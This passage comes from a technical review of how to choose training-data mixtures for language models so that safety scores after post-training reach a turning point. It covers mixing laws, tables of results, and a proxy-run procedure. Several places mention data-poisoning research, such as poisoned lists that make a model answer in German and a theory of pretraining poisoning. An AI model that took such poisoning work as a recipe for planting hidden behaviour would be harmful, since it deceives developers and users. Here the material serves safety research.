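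If the k_i are positive, each exponential is convex, and so is any sum of them with positive weights. The sum can therefore have a minimum inside the range but not a maximum. It could fit toxicity after DPO in the 4chan experiments, which fell and then rose, but not the German answers that Clarke and colleagues measured, which rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew. Reversing the sign of the measure would allow a maximum but rule out a minimum.

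If the rival formula's coefficients can take either sign, its predictions can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, even for a single loss. Two formulas can therefore predict unseen mixtures almost equally well even though only one of them allows a turning point.

### Adding model size and training length

A law fitted to small models describes small models. Ye and colleagues extended theirs in three steps:

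1. They trained models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, for 30 billion tokens each. For each mixture and size, they extrapolated the loss to a longer run.
2. For each mixture, they extrapolated those predictions to a larger model.
3. They fitted the mixing law to the predicted losses and searched it for the best mixture.

They used the result to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. It matched a model trained on the default mixture after 73% as many steps. However, the method depends on three separate fits, and any error in the first two carries over into the third.

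Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put everything into one formula:

L = E + 1/(C_1 h_1^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γₖ) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and h_i the share of domain i. The other symbols are constants to fit. In this "additive" law, the mixture has its own term, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In a second, "joint" law, A and B depend on the mixture, and the best mixture can change as models grow.

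Under either law, a single loss can have a turning point. In an invented example with two domains, the mixture term is 1/(√h + 2√(1 − h)), where h is one domain's share of the data. The term is 0.50 when h is 0%, falls to a minimum of 0.45 at 20%, then rises to 1.00 at 100%.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The average error was 1.4% for the additive law and 1.3% for the joint law. Errors varied widely by domain; the additive law's error was 0.31% on one collection of web pages and 4.45% on Wikipedia.

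The paper estimates that about 10 mixtures are enough to fit a law for three or four domains, and about 20 for six or eight. Its own small runs covered many more mixtures and took roughly four times as much computation as training the 7-billion-parameter model once. The method saves computation only if there are fewer small runs or the final run is much larger.

### Laws based on limited capacity

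The theories of limited capacity described earlier also lead to mixing laws. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) assume that a model of size M divides its capacity among several hidden domains so as to minimise its training loss. Solving for the best division gives, approximately,

L = C + K_1/(q_1^α₁ M^β₁) + … + K_k/(q_k^αₖ M^βₖ),

where q_i is hidden domain i's share of the mixture. As with the exponential law, each term can only rise or only fall along a straight line, and the sum can have a valley but not a peak.

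The formula also predicts how the best mixture changes with model size. If all the β values are equal, model size multiplies every term by the same factor, so the best mixture stays the same. If they differ, the best mixture for a larger model shifts towards the domains whose losses shrink more slowly. For two domains with α = 0.2, β₁ = 0.3 and β₂ = 0.2, if the best share of domain 1 is 50% at one model size, it falls to about 45% for a model ten times as large, and to 36% for one a thousand times as large.

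Li, Gu and Zhang applied the law to midtraining. They fitted it to models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active per token) and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion (1.2 billion active). The table gives a weighted average over seven benchmarks.

| How the mixture was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| By hand, after trying many recipes on the large model | 49.6% |
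| Best mixture for small models, copied | 51.4% |
| Exponential law of Ye and colleagues | 51.9% |
| Law of Shukor and colleagues | 52.6% |
| Capacity-aware law | 53.2% |

The gap between copying a small model's mixture and using the capacity-aware law is 1.8 points. The gaps between the laws are smaller, and without error bars they are weak evidence for one law over another. Every mixture used for fitting was close to a single default, with one domain's share raised or lowered by a fifth, so the experiment is a much stronger test of extrapolation to larger models than to unfamiliar mixtures.

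Dai and Zheng compute numerically how an ideal learner would divide its capacity for any given mixture, instead of using a closed formula. They then add an error term for skills that the model has seen too few times. This term shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn. They report lower errors than earlier laws while fitting far fewer coefficients, and their predicted mixtures also worked well at larger scales than those used for fitting.

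### A law for scarce data

Safety data are often scarce, and a larger share of a scarce source means more repetition. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* includes a law for this case. Let h be the share of the scarce source, U its number of unique tokens and D the total number of training tokens, so that the model sees the source n = hD/U times. The law replaces D with an effective amount of data,

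D_eff = (1 − h)D + τU[1 + s(1 − e^(−(n−1)/s))],

and predicts a loss on the scarce domain of E + A/D_eff^α + γh. The constant τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a general one, and s controls how quickly repeated tokens lose their value. As h grows, the model gives up fresh general text for repeats that teach it less and less. The predicted loss can therefore fall and then rise.

The researchers fitted the law to the first half of their training runs and used it to predict the second half. The law explained 95% of the weighted variation in loss for German text, 88% for mathematics and 71% for text filtered by quality. A version that also accounts for model size explained only 65% for German and 73% for mathematics on the largest model, which they had left out of the fit.

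Predicting the loss well did not guarantee a good choice of mixture. A run wasted tokens if it used more than the best mixture would have needed to reach the same loss. With the law's recommended mixture, the median run wasted 26% of its tokens, and the worst tenth wasted at least 76%. With a law that ignored repetition, the median run wasted 88%.

### Regression on hundreds of tiny models

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a general-purpose regression method instead of a preset formula. The team trained 512 models with one million parameters each on random mixtures of 17 domains. They then fitted a regression that predicts the loss on web pages from each domain's share of the mixture, used it to predict the loss for a large number of simulated mixtures, and averaged the best 100. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter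 model.

The method assumes that mixtures rank in the same order whether the model is tiny or large. It was tested on 64 unseen mixtures, each used to train a 1-billion-parameter model. Predictions from LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual order. Linear regression reached 0.88, but it can't find a turning point because a linear formula always puts the best mixture at an extreme.

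Even with a correlation of 0.97 across widely varying mixtures, the predicted ordering can be wrong about two neighbours such as 10% and 15%, so the correlation is less helpful for locating a turning point than it seems. Decision trees also predict in flat steps, which makes them poor at placing a minimum between sampled points. A more basic obstacle for safety is that a one-million-parameter model cannot hold a conversation, so it has no meaningful refusal rate to measure.

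In the *RegMix* experiments, training more models improved predictions more than training each one for longer, with 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each giving better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each. *Olmix* (2026) recommends a formula like the exponential law, fitted to at least 3(*m* + 1) runs, where *m* is the number of domains. For 24 domains, that is 75 runs. With 118 runs, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the actual results on unseen mixtures was about 0.80, noticeably lower than in *RegMix*, although the two papers used different measures and data.

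*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that several existing methods set the coefficients of their mixing laws inaccurately, which made their results inconsistent. It instead estimates the coefficients during the full run and adjusts the mixture as training proceeds. This approach suits a loss that developers can check at any time better than a safety measure that makes sense only after post-training.

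### Whether the best mixture moves with scale

*RegMix* suggests that the ranking of mixtures barely changes between one million and one billion parameters, but other results suggest that it does change. Ye and colleagues avoid copying mixtures from small models for this reason. In the capacity-aware experiments, the best share of knowledge data grew with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrank. For models that handle text and images, the joint law of Shukor and colleagues predicted that larger models should train on more text. Their additive law, which uses the same mixture at every scale, performed about as well.

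Some of the disagreement disappears if we count passes through the scarce data instead of its share of the mixture. In the experiments on scarce data, the best share for 50 million tokens of German was 9.5% for a 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter one. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes through the German text. However, the best number of passes still varied with the size of the scarce source and the length of training.

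The limited evidence on safety data also suggests that the turning point moves. The bias-variance calculation predicts that the best share shrinks as target data accumulate. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one, and inoculation settings tuned on one Nemotron model did not work reliably on two others.

### Loss as a stand-in for safety

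Nearly all these laws predict loss, and safety scores after post-training may not track loss. In the 4chan experiments, loss after DPO differed by less than 2% between the models, about the size of the average error in the laws of Shukor and colleagues. But toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half as high with 10% 4chan data as with none, an improvement that a mixing law for loss would not have predicted.

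Measuring safety before post-training would also have been misleading, because the toxicity that Li and colleagues measured without steering was lowest when the training data contained no 4chan text.

Li, Gu and Zhang offer a possible bridge from loss to behaviour. They predict each benchmark's accuracy as

C + A/(1 + exp(k_1 L_1 + … + k_N L_N + B)),

where L_1 to L_N are losses on more than 200 validation sets. They fitted this to 80 checkpoints (saved versions of models) and predicted accuracy on 20 others with low error. With more coefficients than checkpoints, a formula like this could easily overfit, and the 20 test checkpoints may have come from the same training runs as the other 80. None of the 14 benchmarks measures safety. Building the same bridge to attack success would require post-training every checkpoint before testing it.

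The closest published attempts at a safety mixing law are each incomplete. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing (2025) fit a law for fine-tuning, the right stage of training, but use it to minimise validation loss rather than unsafe behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) predicts how a model's general quality declines as the share of poisoned data grows, but not how often the model misbehaves.

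*GR-SAP* (2026) measured safety and found a turning point when mixing generated safety data into ordinary fine-tuning at ratios from 0 to 0.3. In most cases, the harmfulness score was lowest at a ratio of about 0.1 and rose again at higher ratios. For a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on mathematics problems from GSM8K, the score on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the ratio approached 0.3. The researchers suggest that too much added data introduces noise that makes the model less reliable at distinguishing what to refuse, but this is untested. They found the best ratio by trying several and did not fit a law to predict it.

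In *MOSAIC*, Dou and Yang (2026) searched for a fine-tuning mixture by scoring safety, over-refusal and instruction following directly. An AI agent studied each model's failures and proposed the next mixture. Every round restarted from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a budget of one million tokens. The safety score began at 2.76 out of 5.

| Round | Safety data | Over-refusal data | Instruction data | Safety score | Over-refusal score (higher is better) |
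|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.23 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 4.46 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 4.67 | 4.41 |

Safety improved as the share of safety data fell from 50% to 35%, but this may not indicate a turning point, because safety scores also differed by up to 0.70 across the last three rounds, which all used the same shares. The agent had changed which examples it drew from each dataset, and with one run per round, chance may also have contributed. A law based on the three shares alone would have predicted the same score for all three rounds.

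### Fitting a curve to the 4chan results

Without a suitable law, a developer can fit a simple curve to a few measured points. For three evenly spaced shares x − d, x and x + d with scores y₁, y₂ and y₃, the parabola through the points has its minimum at

x − d(y₃ − y₁) / [2(y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃)].

After DPO, the ToxiGen scores with 10%, 15% and 20% 4chan data were 27.45, 26.88 and 29.34. A parabola through these three points has its minimum at about 13.4% 4chan data. The RealToxicityPrompts scores were 13.02, 13.19 and 15.97, and the same method puts their minimum at about 12.2%.

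These figures are less precise than they look, because noise alone could shift a score by about a point. The table shows how they change if the middle score changes by one point, and what a least-squares parabola fitted to all five tested shares gives.

| Scores used | Minimum, ToxiGen | Minimum, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Three points as measured | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| Score at 15% one point lower | 14.1% | 13.4% |
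| Score at 15% one point higher | 10.4% | 2.9% |
| All five points, 0% to 20% | 14.4% | 13.7% |

A one-point error in a single score could move the second minimum from 12.2% to 2.9%, well outside the range of the three shares used to estimate it. But according to the two three-point parabolas, any share between 10% and 16% gives toxicity within one point of the minimum on both tests, so a developer who wants low toxicity after DPO gains little from locating the minimum more exactly.

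The choice of post-training also matters, since steering worked best at a 10% share. A curve fitted to models with one billion parameters cannot show where the minimum would be for a larger model.

### Cheaper substitutes for proxy runs

Model merging replaces many proxy runs with a few. A developer trains a separate copy of a model on each dataset, then averages the copies' weights in the proportions of the mixture under test. With five datasets, five training runs can approximate any number of mixtures. Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025), in *Merge to Mix*, use this method to choose datasets for fine-tuning, and *MergeMix* (2026) does the same for midtraining, scoring the merged models on benchmarks instead of predicting their loss.

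*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) explains that the approximation holds only while training changes the weights very little. Merging therefore suits midtraining and fine-tuning, where all copies start from the same trained model, better than pretraining from scratch.

Merging could also miss interactions that produce some turning points. In Clarke and colleagues' Qwen experiments, German answers became common only when a single model trained on both poisoned and clean lists. Averaging two models, one trained on each kind of list, would probably not reproduce the behaviour, although nobody appears to have checked.

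A related approximation averages the models' predictions instead of their weights. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) includes a proof that a sufficiently flexible model trained on a mixture should predict roughly the weighted average of what its sources contain. Suppose two sources have the same prompts, but 2% of the answers are harmful in one and 30% in the other. An ideal model with unlimited data would then give harmful answers at a rate that rises in a straight line from 2% to 30% as the second source's share grows. Any turning point in this simple case must therefore come from limited data, limited capacity, generalisation to new prompts or later training.

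Bayesian optimization reduces the number of runs by using the results so far to choose each new one. It estimates how good each mixture is and how uncertain that estimate is, then tests a mixture where a good result seems most likely or the uncertainty is greatest. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) also lets the method choose each run's model size and training length, so it can rule out poor mixtures with runs that use little compute. It found the best mixture 2.6 times as fast as earlier methods of this type. *MixAtlas* (2026) applies a similar idea to the midtraining of models that handle text and images, using proxy models of about 500 million parameters.

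Methods that search for the best mixture do few runs elsewhere. This is efficient for choosing a mixture, but showing that a curve turns requires repeated runs on both sides of the turning point. For fine-tuning, a developer may not need a substitute for runs at the target size. Dou and Yang's five rounds of training and evaluation took about 2.2 hours on four GPUs, so a full sweep at that size with several seeds per point would have been practical.

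### A procedure for locating a turn

For pretraining and midtraining, where full-size sweeps are too expensive, the evidence above suggests the following procedure.

1. Choose the safety measure before training anything, and decide how much weight to give competing measures such as attack success and over-refusal.
2. Run a coarse sweep at two or more model sizes, with several seeds at each share. The smallest models must be capable enough to score above the floor on the chosen measure. Record the share, the number of unique tokens and the number of passes for every run, because two sizes may agree on one of these and disagree on the others.
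3. Give every proxy run the same post-training that the final model will receive, then measure safety.
4. Add shares on both sides of any apparent turn, and test the new models on new prompts.
5. Fit several rival shapes, including a curve that only levels off, and compare their predictions for points left out of the fit. A sum of two exponentials and a constant has five coefficients, so it can pass exactly through five points, as in the DPO results, and leave nothing to check it against. Apply a U-shape test that examines both slopes.
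6. Write down the predicted best share for a larger model, then train that model at the predicted share and at one share on either side.

The last step takes a lot of compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a proxy run with a tenth of each uses about 1% of the full run's compute. Suppose a developer tests seven shares with three seeds each at that size, repeats the sweep with a thirtieth of the full run's parameters and tokens, and later adds four shares with three seeds each at the larger proxy size. These 54 runs use about 35% of the full run's compute. Three confirmation runs, each with a third of the parameters and a third of the tokens, add another 33%, excluding post-training and evaluation.

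A developer who skips the confirmation saves almost half the budget but has to assume that the turning point does not move as models get larger. In the sweep with 50 million tokens of German, using the smaller model's best share would have given the larger model five times the best amount of German, or about 100 passes over those tokens instead of 20.
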